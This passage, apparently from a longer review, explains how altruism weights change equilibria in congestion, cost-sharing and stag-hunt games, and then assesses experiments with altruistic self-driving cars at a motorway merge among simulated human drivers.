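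A high finite selfishness level can be just as harmless. Suppose two drivers choose between a long road that always takes 29 minutes and a short road that takes 10 minutes for each car on it. The best outcome puts one driver on each road, for a total of 39 minutes. If the driver on the long road switches, both take 20 minutes. The switch saves that driver 9 minutes and delays the other by 10, so w has to be at least 0.9 to prevent it. But the switch raises the total by only one minute. The selfishness level compares the gain from deviating with the harm to others, and a designer also needs to know how large that harm is.

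The effect of altruism also depends on whose welfare the total includes. In Cournot competition the total covers only the firms' profits, so the best joint outcome has a higher price than the selfish equilibrium. Making pricing agents altruistic towards each other would therefore help them act as a cartel.

### Altruists can get stuck

A selfishness level guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, and the players may still end up in a worse one. In an example from Apt and Schäfer, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, and both get nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because a player who switches alone helps nobody.

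The motorway merge has the same problem when several cars must cooperate to open a gap. Suppose two cars in the lane each lose one second by slowing down, and the merging driver saves ten seconds, but only if both do. If the other car slows down, slowing changes an agent's reward by 10w − 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium once w reaches 0.1. If the other car doesn't slow down, slowing changes the reward by −1 even at w = 1, so keeping the gap closed remains an equilibrium.

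A higher weight makes the good equilibrium easier to reach. The agent benefits from slowing down if it expects the other car to do so with a probability above 1/(10w), which is 20% at w = 0.5 and 10% at w = 1. This is a modest requirement for two cars, but it becomes harder to meet if more cars must cooperate. If five cars all have to slow down, and each starts training by doing so half the time, the chance that the other four all slow down is 1 in 16. An agent would then need a weight above 1.6 to benefit, so agents that count everyone equally (w = 1) would learn to keep the gap closed.

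Altruism can create a bad equilibrium that selfish players would escape. Chen and colleagues construct one with shared costs. Suppose ten neighbours share a minibus that costs 20 a day, when another costs only 1. The passengers on each bus divide its cost equally, so each neighbour pays 2. A selfish neighbour would switch to the cheap bus and pay 1, and the others would soon follow. A neighbour with w = 0.5 would also consider the other nine, who would have to pay 20 between them instead of 18. Switching saves the neighbour 1 and costs the others 2, which counts as 1 after weighting, so the neighbour has no reason to switch. All ten are in the same position, so the group keeps paying 20 times what it needs to. With w = 0.9, the expensive bus could cost 100 and everyone would still stay on it.

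### Does altruism make the worst case better or worse?

Game theorists measure this problem with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Researchers usually calculate the highest value of each ratio across a class of games, so the results bound the worst case and don't predict what happens in a typical game.

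Chen and colleagues calculated the price of anarchy for altruistic players in several classes of games, building on 2010 results by Caragiannis and colleagues for congestion games. In a congestion game, players choose roads or other resources that get slower as more people use them. In a linear congestion game, each extra user adds the same delay. In a cost-sharing game, players divide the cost of whatever they use, as on the minibus. In a utility game, players choose what to provide to a group, and each addition is worth less the more the group already has, as when taxi firms decide which districts to cover. The last row covers linear congestion games in which everyone picks one road from the same list.

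| Type of game | Price of anarchy at w = 0 | At weight w | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 3 |
| Cost sharing among n players | n | n/(1 − w) | No limit |
| Utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one road each from the same list | 4/3 | 4/(3 + w) | 1 |

Altruism helps only in the last of these classes. Chen and colleagues explain that an altruistic player considers the many people a change of strategy might affect. Altruists therefore have reasons to keep their current strategy that selfish players don't have, so more outcomes, both good and bad, can be stable.

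More altruism therefore improves the best equilibrium but worsens the worst one. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, found the exact price of stability for linear congestion games. In terms of w, this is (1 + √3)/(w + √3), which falls from about 1.58 for selfish players to 1.22 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. For ten players in a cost-sharing game, the results of Chen and colleagues imply that raising w from 0 to 0.5 doubles the price of anarchy from 10 to 20, while their upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2.9 to 2.0. More altruism is an advantage if a designer can steer the agents towards a good equilibrium, for example through their starting policy, but otherwise it could make the outcome better or worse.

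Players with w = 1 all want the lowest total cost, but they can still end up with a total three times the minimum. Chen and colleagues give an example with three drivers and six roads. At w = 1, each user's cost is 2 per driver on three of the roads and 1 per driver on the other three. If each driver takes a separate pair of roads, one of each kind, the total cost is 9. If each driver instead takes a longer route through three roads, so that two drivers share each of the higher-cost roads, each driver's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27. No driver can lower this total alone, because if one switches to the short route, two roads become less crowded but a third becomes more crowded, and the total is still 27.

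Other changes to the agents' objective help only to a limited extent. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024), even the best-designed objective for agents that choose separately can't guarantee a price of anarchy below about 2.012 in linear congestion games. Much of the inefficiency therefore comes from each agent choosing alone, so the paper examines groups of agents that choose together.

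Randomness can also keep altruists from coordinating. Suppose ten drivers choose among ten identical roads, and each road's delay equals the number of cars on it. The best total delay is 10, with one car on each road. If every driver picks a road at random, the expected total is 19. Chen and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium at every level of altruism from 0 to 1, because no driver gains by favouring one road when the others are equally likely to be on any of them. The improvement in the last row of the table therefore applies only if each driver settles on a particular road. This limitation matters for learning agents, which often choose at random early in training.

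Raising w above 1 makes outcomes worse. In linear congestion games, the price of anarchy is then 2 + w, according to the results of Caragiannis and colleagues, so it is 6 at w = 4. The best equilibrium deteriorates too. By Bilò's formula, the price of stability is about 2.1 at w = 4. This happens because an agent with a weight of 4 will accept a 30-minute detour to save another driver 10 minutes. These weights apply to the sum of the others' costs, so they don't conflict with the earlier finding that a weight on the mean may have to exceed 4. A designer who uses the mean should convert the weight to the sum before deciding whether it is too high.

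### When only some drivers are altruistic

So far, every player has had the same weight, but a self-driving fleet will share the road with people, who may have any weight. In games where everyone picks one road from the same list, a partly altruistic population still does better than a selfish one. Chen and colleagues show that if a share q of the players is entirely altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2q)/(3 − q). This bound falls from 4/3 when all players are selfish to 1.2 when half are altruistic.

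In linear congestion games generally, the guarantee is weaker for mixed populations. Bilò's upper limit is 4 when weights range from 0 to 1, compared with 2.5 if everyone is selfish and 3 if everyone has w = 1. Bilò did not find a game that reaches 4, so the true maximum may be lower.

Altruism may also remove stable outcomes. Hoefer and Skopalik's *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) shows that adding altruists can change whether a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) exists, and whether players who keep switching to better options eventually stop. In linear congestion games, a pure equilibrium always exists if each player gives all the others the same weight, even if some players are more altruistic than others. But Bilò constructs a three-player game with no pure equilibrium, in which players give different weights to different people and don't always return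 the weight they receive. Toghi and colleagues' self-driving cars fit this description, since they weight machines and humans differently. Bilò's example is a reason to check whether their training is stable, though it doesn't prove instability, because a motorway merge is not a linear congestion game.

Heavy traffic is easier to analyse if each car is treated as a negligible part of the flow. In these models, an altruistic driver minimises their own travel time plus the delay their car adds for everyone else. If all drivers do this, traffic reaches the lowest possible total delay. The trap with three drivers and six roads can't occur, because whenever there is a better way to divide the traffic, some small change always reduces the total delay.

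The result fails when only some of the drivers are altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) describes a network of three roads in which altruists make things worse. Suppose half of the cars belong to a fleet that is not allowed to use the third road. The first road always takes 39 minutes, and the third always takes 20. The second road's travel time is proportional to the number of cars on it, and is 20 minutes when it carries half of all traffic.

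If everyone is selfish, the fleet takes the second road, the other drivers take the third, and everyone arrives in 20 minutes. Now suppose the fleet becomes altruistic. Each fleet car on the second road spends 20 minutes there and adds a total of 20 minutes to the other cars' trips, which makes 40. The fleet moves to the first road, which takes 39. As it leaves, selfish drivers move from the third road to the second until the second takes 20 minutes again. They arrive no sooner than before, while the fleet takes almost twice as long, so the average rises from 20 minutes to 29.5.

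Brown proves that this is nearly the worst case for roads of this kind. If delays grow linearly with traffic, mixing altruistic and selfish drivers can raise total delay to at most 1.5 times its all-selfish level, reached at an even split. By comparison, complete selfishness can raise total delay to at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. The harm from mixing is smaller when either group is small, with a limit of 1.1 times the all-selfish level when 10% of drivers are altruists. But if delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, an even split can triple the all-selfish total. These limits apply to series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side.

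Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that adding altruists never increases total delay in a series-parallel network if every driver may use every possible route. Altruists can increase delay if some drivers are kept off a route or if a route is closed to everyone. In the three-road example, the fleet could not use a road that was open to others. Hill and Brown also give an example in which the rules are the same for everyone, but drivers coming from one road may not continue onto another, as with a banned turn. When half of the drivers become altruistic, they move to a slower bypass, the selfish drivers take over the roads they left, and total delay rises from 4 to 5.

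Most cities have streets that link parallel routes and turns that are banned, so they don't meet these conditions. Hill and Brown also consider only drivers who are either completely selfish or completely altruistic. They leave open what happens when several groups are each partly altruistic, as would happen on a road shared by people and a fleet with w = 0.5.

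## When do other agents' preference parameters matter?

Which outcomes are stable in these games depends on how altruistic every player is, but a self-driving car cannot observe how much the driver behind it cares about others. Designers can define the car's reward without using that preference parameter, but some games still require predicting what the driver will do.

### Outcomes or satisfaction

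Rewards based on plain outcomes, such as another driver's speed or delay, need nobody's preference parameter, but they leave out part of what people care about. A father who gets through a junction while his daughter's car is stuck behind him isn't satisfied, however short his own delay. The alternative is the circular kind of reward mentioned earlier, in which agent A cares about B's satisfaction, meaning B's own outcome plus B's concern for A. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied circular definitions of this kind and asked when they give each person a single, definite ranking of outcomes. With outcomes x, satisfactions S, and weights a for A and b for B:

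S_A = x_A + a·S_B

S_B = x_B + b·S_A

Putting the second line into the first gives S_A = x_A + a·x_B + ab·S_A, and therefore:

S_A = (x_A + a·x_B)/(1 − ab)

B's weight appears only in the denominator, so it rescales A's satisfaction without changing A's choices, as long as ab is less than 1.

A third agent changes this. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.3 on the satisfaction of both B and C. If B and C are indifferent to each other, A's effective weight on each one's outcome is 0.3. Now suppose B and C each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's satisfaction, and B gains one unit. This adds 0.3 to A's satisfaction directly. It also raises C's satisfaction by 0.5, which adds 0.15 to A's. The rise in C's satisfaction then raises B's by another 0.25, which adds 0.075 to A's. These effects continue and add up to 0.6, which is A's effective weight on B's outcome.

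| How B and C feel about each other | A's effective weight on B | A's effective weight on C |
|---|---|---|
| Both indifferent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each weights the other at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B weights C at 0.5, C is indifferent | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Each weights the other at −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If A can give up 1 so that B gains 2, A refuses when B and C are indifferent to each other, because 2 × 0.3 is less than 1, but helps when they are fond of each other. A therefore needs to know B's and C's parameters for each other to choose correctly. Their feelings about A still don't affect the choice, because they feed back into A's own satisfaction and only rescale it, as in the two-agent case.

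Chen and colleagues, whose players count only one another's direct costs, mention that recursive definitions like Bergstrom's reduce to theirs under suitable conditions. The conditions matter because, in the third row of the table, A's satisfaction reduces to a weighted sum of outcomes with different weights on B and C, whereas Chen and colleagues have each player weight all the others equally.

The circular definition also breaks down if people care too much about each other. It works if each agent's weights on the others, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1, because each round of reactions is then smaller than the one before. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss two people who each weight the other's satisfaction at 2. The equations have exactly one solution, S_A = −(x_A + 2x_B)/3, in which both people become happier whenever either loses something. No plausible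 chain of reactions leads to that solution. If A loses 1, B's satisfaction falls by 2, A's then falls by a further 4, and the falls keep doubling without end.

Ray and Vohra also prove that if players affect one another only through their satisfaction, and the system of equations is well behaved, then in every Nash equilibrium nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This holds even if the players hate one another. The theorem doesn't support rewarding satisfaction in social dilemmas, because it doesn't cover them. A driver who brakes, for example, gives time to the merging driver directly, whatever the braking driver's own satisfaction. Ray and Vohra show that the Prisoner's Dilemma fits their framework only if it violates one of the theorem's conditions.

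The main argument for using satisfaction is that it takes into account everything people care about, including each other. However, it also takes into account their hatreds. In the last row of the table, two drivers who dislike each other count for less, though they need the gap just as much. Using plain outcomes avoids this.

### Kindness that depends on the other's kindness

A designer might instead want an agent that is kind only to the kind. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a model of people in which the weight that player i puts on player j's money is:

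(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)

Here a is a person's altruism, from −1 for extreme spite to 1 for caring about others as much as oneself, and λ measures how much the other person's altruism matters. Nobody can observe anyone else's a. When λ = 0, the formula is an ordinary altruism weight, but at any higher value the objective also depends on the other person's a.

Levine argues that λ = 0 cannot explain how people play the ultimatum game, where one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the data he used, about half of the demands were close to $6. To match the rejection rates, the people who made these demands must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for $7, which would leave them $3. If λ = 0, they must therefore put a weight of −3/7 on the other player's money. But people that spiteful would have done better to demand $7 themselves.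 If λ is above 0, a large demand suggests that the other player is spiteful, so even someone who is not very spiteful might reject it.

Levine settled on λ = 0.45 and three types of people: 28% altruists with a = 0.29, 52% "normal" people with a = −0.22, and 20% spiteful people with a = −0.9. An altruist then puts a weight of 0.29 on another altruist, 0.13 on a normal person and −0.08 on a spiteful one. The formula is more useful here than the percentages, because the estimates are hard to believe in full. They imply that 72% of people would pay to make an average stranger poorer, whereas the sliding-scale test of social value orientation classifies more than half of people as prosocial.

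An agent with this objective sometimes doesn't need to know whom it has met. Because the formula is linear in aⱼ, the agent can use the population average, about −0.21. Levine tried this on a public goods game run by Isaac and Walker, with groups of four and ten. When each token contributed returned 0.75 to every player, the model predicts that only the altruists, 28% of people, contribute. Actual contributions in the final round were 29% of the maximum in groups of four and 24% in groups of ten. With a return of 0.3, the model predicts no contributions, and players contributed 0% and 7%, respectively. The predicted totals match well, but the model cannot explain why most contributors gave only some of their tokens.

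The average is no longer enough once people's actions reveal something about their preferences. Levine also studied a game in which two players take turns either to take most of a pot of money or to pass, which doubles it. By his estimate, all altruistic second players pass on their first turn, but only 51% of all second players do. Passing therefore raises the probability that a second player is an altruist from 28% to 0.28/0.51, or 55%. A reward based on Levine's formula would have to change during the game to reflect this evidence.

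### Will the other hunter turn up?

Even if the reward depends only on outcomes, an agent may need to predict what others will do. In the donation game it doesn't, because the altruism weight at which helping becomes the better choice is the same whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt it does. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. If both go for the stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3.

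Suppose an agent has altruism weight w and believes that its partner will go for the stag with probability p. If the partner does, joining in rather than catching a hare raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and the partner's by 4, so the reward rises by 1 + 4w. If the partner catches a hare, going for the stag costs the agent 3 and does nothing for the partner. The stag is the better choice if p(1 + 4w) is greater than 3(1 − p), which simplifies to:

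p > 3/(4(1 + w))

A selfish agent has to be more than 75% sure that its partner will hunt the stag before it does the same. The threshold falls to 50% at w = 0.5 and to 37.5% at w = 1. Altruism divides the required confidence by 1 + w whenever the safe option gives the same reward regardless of what the partner does. The threshold never reaches zero, because an agent that is certain its partner will hunt a hare achieves nothing by hunting the stag.

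The agent needs to know how its partner behaves. Knowing the partner's altruism weight would help, but it wouldn't be enough. A partner with w = 1 will still catch a hare if it thinks the agent is less than 37.5% likely to hunt the stag. Even if two agents each know that the other is this altruistic, both could catch hares because each expects the other to.

Contracts can remove the need for prediction, but agents may have to swap large shares of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents commit in advance to give one another fixed shares of their future rewards, so that cooperating becomes each agent's best choice whatever the others do. No agent then needs private knowledge about the others. In the donation game, the two players had to swap at least a quarter of their rewards. In the stag hunt, they would have to swap all of them, because a player who hunts stag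 alone earns nothing and needs the partner's entire reward of 3 to make up for not hunting hare.

### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tested whether altruism helps when the agents have to learn what to expect. Their prosocial agents counted a partner's reward as much as their own (w = 1). The training program used the partner's true rewards but gave the agent no information about whether the partner was prosocial.

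They began with a theorem about agents that form a belief about their partner, choose the best response and adjust the belief after each round. Raising either agent's altruism weight enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. If just one agent's weight is high enough, the pair ends up hunting together whatever the starting beliefs. That weight can be so high that the agent has to ignore its own payoff completely, as in the game above, where a hare is worth 3 whatever happens.

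Suppose A is an altruist with w = 1 and B is selfish. Both start by expecting the other to hunt the stag half the time, and after each round they move this estimate a tenth of the way towards what the other just did. After A has hunted alone for three rounds, its estimate has dropped to 36% and it gives up, while B's has risen to 64%, still too low for B to join. With w = 2.2, A would carry on, and B would join it in the eighth round. A loses 21 in total over its seven lone hunts, but each joint hunt earns it 1 more than a hare would, so after 21 joint hunts it has recovered its losses, even counting only its own payoff.

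Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments gave a reward of 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. They trained the agents by policy gradient, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. Pairs of selfish agents did badly when the penalty for hunting alone was high. Making both agents prosocial made joint hunting more likely, and making only one prosocial worked almost as well, though neither change guaranteed it.

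Larger groups were harder to influence. In a star-shaped network of five agents, where four interacted only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of coordinating. When all five interacted with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, five players chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the least effort anyone made. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the project offered a high reward.

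The way the prosocial reward was built may explain part of that failure. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed each agent's reward with the group's average. If the average includes the agent itself and the two parts are weighted equally, each other player's reward counts a sixth as much as the agent's own. Suppose one more unit of effort lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises everybody's by 2, but the increase comes only if all five make the effort. For the effort to be worthwhile, the agent would have to expect each of the other four to make it with a probability of at least 74%. If it counted everyone equally, the threshold would be 56%, which is still a lot to expect from four learners choosing at random.

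Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in small video games, where hunting or waiting takes a sequence of moves. In their Harvest game, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both players. Making one agent prosocial was enough to help, because an agent whose partner waits soon learns that waiting earns more points. In their grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent helped little. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, which usually runs into it before its partner is in position, gets gored and learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also had a reason to protect the other from being gored. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they almost never caught it together by chance.

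These experiments are good evidence that a learner can benefit from altruism without knowing its partner's preference parameter. But every partner was also learning, and Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that if a partner doesn't adapt, the agent is better off selfish. They also warn that in a social dilemma, as opposed to a stag hunt, a lone prosocial agent may be exploited.

### Learning against the average partner

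Reinforcement learning doesn't need a value for the missing parameter, because the agent learns from what its partners do. Suppose an agent meets a new partner every round, and 60% of them hunt the stag. After enough rounds, its estimate of the reward from hunting is an average over all the partners it has met. At w = 0 the agent needs 75% of partners to hunt, so it learns to catch hares. At w = 0.5 it learns to hunt. No policy can do better in a single meeting with a stranger who looks like all the others. If the agent can see a useful difference between partners, it learns a separate average for each kind. For example, a car might learn that vans make room more often than taxis do.

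If an agent meets the same partner repeatedly, a policy with memory can earn more than always making the same choice. Suppose the agent is selfish, each partnership lasts ten rounds, and 60% of partners always hunt the stag while the rest never do. Always catching hares earns 30, and always hunting the stag earns 24 on average. An agent with memory can catch a hare in the first round, see what its partner does, and copy that in the remaining rounds. This involves no risk and doesn't require identifying anyone's altruism weight, and it earns 39 with a stag hunter and 30 with the others, or 35.4 on average.

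However, if both agents wait and watch, they both catch hares for all ten rounds. Altruism helps here too, by making an agent more willing to go first. Suppose some partners copy the agent's previous move, starting with a hare, and the rest always catch hares. The agent can test its partner by going for the stag in the first two rounds, then go back to hares if the partner hasn't joined in. It gets 36 in total if the partner is a copier and 24 otherwise, compared with 30 for never trying. A selfish agent should therefore try this only if more than half of its partners are copiers. At w = 1, it is worth trying if more than 29% are, because the agent also counts the 9 that a copier gains over the ten rounds.

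All of this depends on the partners in training resembling the partners the agent meets later. If the agent with w = 0.5, which learned to hunt when 60% of partners did, moves to a population where only 40% do, hunting is no longer worthwhile even under its altruistic reward, which requires 50% of partners to hunt. If training has ended, the agent will keep hunting and earn 1.6 per round instead of the 3 it could have earned. If it is still learning, it will eventually adjust after many rounds of hunting alone.

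Memory offers some protection against such a change, provided that training included the new kinds of behaviour in some form. Du and colleagues describe systems that prepare a good response to each of several types of teammate, then classify a new teammate by its actions. A new teammate who fits none of the types may get the wrong response. Du and colleagues consider exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training to be a core challenge. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, similarly argues that if agents that are always kind have only met cooperation, nobody can be confident about what they will do when someone refuses to cooperate.

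### Training with preferences that keep changing

Baker's solution was to vary the preference parameters deliberately. At the start of each episode, his training program divides the agents into random groups and draws random weights that determine how much of its reward each agent shares with the others in its group. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise varies, so one agent may have clear evidence that it and its partner share rewards while the partner has little. Because the agents' neural networks have memory, an agent that can't tell whether its partner shares rewards with it can benefit from tracking what the partner does and responding to it.

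One test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game, in which helping takes 2 from the helper's payoff and adds 4 to the partner's. Under Baker's rules for drawing the weights, an agent in the two-player game is in a group of its own, and so entirely selfish, in half of the episodes. In another three eighths, it cares enough about its partner to gain by helping, no matter what the partner does.

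Baker then tested the agents without the sharing and the noise, so each one's reward was just its own payoff. Agents trained selfishly from the start had learned always to refuse. The agents trained with random preferences cooperated with one another, refused more often against a program that always refused, and cooperated more with one that always helped. Noisier weights made them cooperate sooner. When Baker instead used teams that shared rewards equally and let the agents see this clearly, they never learned to reciprocate. He also found it crucial that the agents had different information from one another and practised against earlier versions of themselves.

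Uncertainty about others' preferences was useful here, because Baker's agents learned to reciprocate when they were unsure how much others cared. They needed the altruism in their rewards only during training. The training program still needed everyone's true rewards to calculate the shared ones. It also had the exact value of every preference parameter, since it had generated them.

The agents could judge others by reputation to some extent. In groups of three, an agent that had only watched the others play usually treated a helper and a refuser differently when it played them. In a harder test, an agent played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play against a program that always refused, and then played against both. It should have helped its old partner and refused the program. In the best runs, it cooperated with the partner up to 60% more than with the program,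 but it was far from consistent. More practice against past versions of agents improved this considerably, which again suggests that variety in training matters.

The partners in these tests were either agents trained with the same method or programs that always did the same thing. A human driver who lets cars in on some days and cuts them off on others is a harder partner than either.

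## Did cooperation emerge among drivers of unknown disposition?

In 2021, Toghi and colleagues put altruistic self-driving cars on a simulated motorway among human drivers whose social value orientation (SVO) varied and was unknown to the cars. The cars learned to make room for a merging vehicle, but the evidence that they also learned what the drivers around them were like is much weaker.

### The simulated motorway

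Each episode lasts 18 seconds and involves four self-driving cars and 20 human-driven ones. The merging vehicle comes down the slip road at roughly 24 metres per second and cannot stop. If no car lets it in, it crashes into a barrier at the end of the road.

Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions and speeds that made the merge difficult but possible, to avoid episodes in which the vehicle could merge without help or the other cars had no chance to help. The results therefore measure performance in hard cases and can't be used to estimate how often altruism would matter in ordinary traffic.

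Two standard formulas from traffic research control the human drivers. One sets their speed: a driver accelerates towards a preferred speed and slows down if the vehicle ahead gets too close. The other decides when they change lanes. A driver moves over if this wouldn't make the car behind brake too hard, and if:

own gain + sin φ × (gain to the car behind in the new lane + gain to the car behind in the old lane) > 0.2

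The gains are changes in acceleration, in metres per second squared, and φ is the driver's SVO angle. For example, changing lanes might increase a driver's acceleration by 0.5 but reduce that of the car behind in the new lane by 0.6. A selfish driver changes lanes because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2, while a driver at 45° stays because 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.6 is only 0.07.

The drivers' angles follow a distribution that Garapin, Muller and Rahali measured in 2015 with the trust game, in which one person sends money to another, who may send some back. Using measured angles is better than inventing them, but people's generosity with money may not predict well how they drive. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers still lacked a measure of drivers' social preferences that works across different traffic situations.

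The self-driving cars share data by radio. Each one also observes whether a person or a program is driving each nearby vehicle, and that vehicle's last ten manoeuvres, but it doesn't know what the vehicle will do next. At each step, a self-driving car can change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

All four cars use the same policy. During training, the program updates one car's copy while keeping the other three fixed, then copies the new version to all four and moves on to the next car. This keeps the environment stable for short periods while each car learns. The merge takes up only a few steps of each episode, so the program also adjusts how often it replays each moment to keep ordinary cruising from dominating the training. After 15,000 training episodes, Toghi and colleagues tested the cars on 2,000 new episodes with a wider range of starting conditions.

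### What altruism changed

When all four cars were altruistic, 12.2% of merges failed and 12.8% of episodes included a crash. When one car was altruistic and the other three were selfish, 74.4% of merges failed and 74.5% of episodes included a crash. The average distance travelled was 334.4 metres with four altruists and 268.5 metres with one, partly because a crashed car travels no further.

A gap this large over so many test episodes is not due to chance. But because Toghi and colleagues designed the merge to be impossible with only one car's help, the lone altruist's failure mainly confirms that the design worked.

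The comparison with entirely selfish cars is more informative. Among those cars, most merges failed when a simulated human drove the merging vehicle. The simulated drivers are rather cautious, so a bolder one might have merged without help. Toghi and colleagues checked this by having a trained self-driving car do the merging. It took more risks and succeeded more often, but still failed in more than a third of episodes when the other cars were selfish.

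In their companion paper on cars that sympathise with human drivers, Toghi and colleagues ran a similar comparison of selfish cars, cars that cared only about other self-driving cars, and cars that cared about everyone. The table gives their results, and its third column applies the main paper's rule for who receives the merge bonus.

| Who drives the merging vehicle | Whom the other cars care about | Can they earn the merge bonus? | Result |
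|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Only themselves | No | Most merges fail |
| A person | Self-driving cars | No | Most merges fail |
| A person | Everyone | Yes | Most merges succeed |
| A program | Only themselves | No | More than half fail |
| A program | Self-driving cars | Yes | Almost all succeed |
| A program | Everyone | Yes | Almost all succeed, slightly more safely |

Merges usually succeeded when the cars could earn the bonus and usually failed when they couldn't. Since the bonus dominates training, it could explain the whole pattern.

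There is some evidence that general concern for other vehicles can be enough for cooperation to emerge. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) gives a reward formula that adds up the performance of the other vehicles, including the merging one, using measures such as distance and speed. Cars trained at 45° learned to open a gap for the merging vehicle, which then typically travelled about 450 metres, compared with about 220 when the cars were selfish. The formula has no bonus for merges, so if the program used it as printed, the cars learned this without one. However, the experiment assumed that every human driver was selfish, so it didn't test the cars among people of different dispositions.

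### The guide car

The cars ahead of the gap speed up, while the car that meets the merging vehicle holds back the traffic behind it. Toghi and colleagues call this the "guide" car. In the main paper's example, the guide car slows down and then moves left, which opens a space in the right-hand lane. Once the other vehicle has merged, a human driver is blocking the guide car's new lane, so the guide car moves back to the right and speeds up.

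The guide car's behaviour depends on the surrounding traffic. In one example from the actor-critic paper, human drivers occupy the lane to the left, so the guide car stays in its lane and brakes. In another, a human driver blocks the way ahead but the left lane is free, so the guide car moves left.

The amount of altruism also affects how the guide car behaves. In the companion paper, a guide car whose reward gives human drivers a lot of weight keeps the vehicles behind it slow until the merging vehicle has a safe path. A guide car that gives them less weight brakes briefly, then accelerates and passes the merging vehicle. The merge succeeds either way, but the more altruistic car gives up more distance.

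To check whether holding up a queue for one vehicle was worthwhile overall, Toghi and colleagues measured distances separately for human drivers and self-driving cars. Both groups travelled further on average when the self-driving cars were altruistic than when they were selfish. The slowdown affected only some of the vehicles behind, because gaps in the queue absorbed it.

The guide car's plan doesn't depend on other drivers' goodwill. The formula for a human driver's speed doesn't include their SVO angle, so generous and spiteful drivers alike brake behind a slow car if they stay in their lane. They might change lanes to escape, and their SVO can affect that decision. This is still a sensible way to handle drivers of unknown disposition, because the plan works about equally well with most of them.

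### Did the cars learn what the drivers were like?

Toghi and colleagues propose that altruistic cars "implicitly learn the SVO" (social value orientation) of human drivers. They support this with one example of the guide car's manoeuvres, and also observe that the cars have learned not to expect human drivers to slow down for the merging vehicle.

That is knowledge about drivers in general, and a car could learn it without ever telling a generous driver from a selfish one. It remains accurate in these tests because the test drivers come from the same distribution as the training drivers.

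The cars have little chance to learn more in the simulation. A driver's SVO enters only the lane-change formula, where it affects only close decisions like the one in the earlier example. If a driver would gain 2 from a lane change and the car behind would lose 0.6, drivers at 0° and 45° both move over, so the other cars can't tell them apart by watching. The companion paper's cars choose one manoeuvre per second. If the main experiment used the same rate, ten past manoeuvres cover about ten seconds, and many drivers will face no close decision in that time.

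The formula also leaves out the kind of altruism that matters most here, which is letting another vehicle merge. It counts the cars behind the driver in the old and new lanes, but not a vehicle waiting on the slip road. A motorway driver with an SVO of 90° therefore has no more reason to let someone in than a selfish driver has. An altruistic driver on the slip road can even be more reluctant to merge than a selfish one, because the formula counts the braking that merging would force on the car behind.

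The project's papers conflict on whether cars can infer human drivers' social preferences. The actor-critic paper describes cars that implicitly model drivers' SVO in real time, although it assumes all of those drivers are selfish. A year later, Valiente and colleagues wrote that it is "almost impossible to infer" drivers' social preferences and traits during a short encounter. The later view seems more plausible for a merge that takes a few seconds.

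Replaying the same traffic many times while changing only the SVO of the driver behind the guide car would help to settle the matter, but none of the papers reports such a test. If the guide car's actions changed to suit the driver's disposition after that driver had begun to act differently, the car would have learned to recognise the disposition. Any change before then would mean something was wrong with the test.

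The self-driving cars also knew a lot about one another, in effect, because all four had the same SVO and policy, and each could tell which of its neighbours were self-driving. In one comparison, removing the label that identified self-driving cars raised the share of failed merges from 3.8% to 5.0%. Cooperation emerged between copies of one program, which could rely on each other while treating human drivers as obstacles that move in fairly predictable ways. Cars from rival manufacturers, with different policies and weights, would be a much harder test.

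### When the traffic changes

The cars have to cope with new starting positions as well as new kinds of driver. The companion paper varied the starting positions and compared several neural networks. The type of network used in the main experiment led to crashes in 6.2% of episodes when starting positions varied little, 65.2% when they varied moderately and 78.9% when they varied a lot. A larger network, which takes in ten successive images of the traffic, kept crashes below 5% in all three conditions. An altruistic reward therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the network can't apply what it has learned to unfamiliar traffic.

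Valiente and colleagues then created three types of human driver by adjusting the speed and lane-change formulas, running the simulation and classifying how aggressive the resulting behaviour looked. The distances in the table below are each type's target gaps at 25 metres per second, calculated from the published settings.

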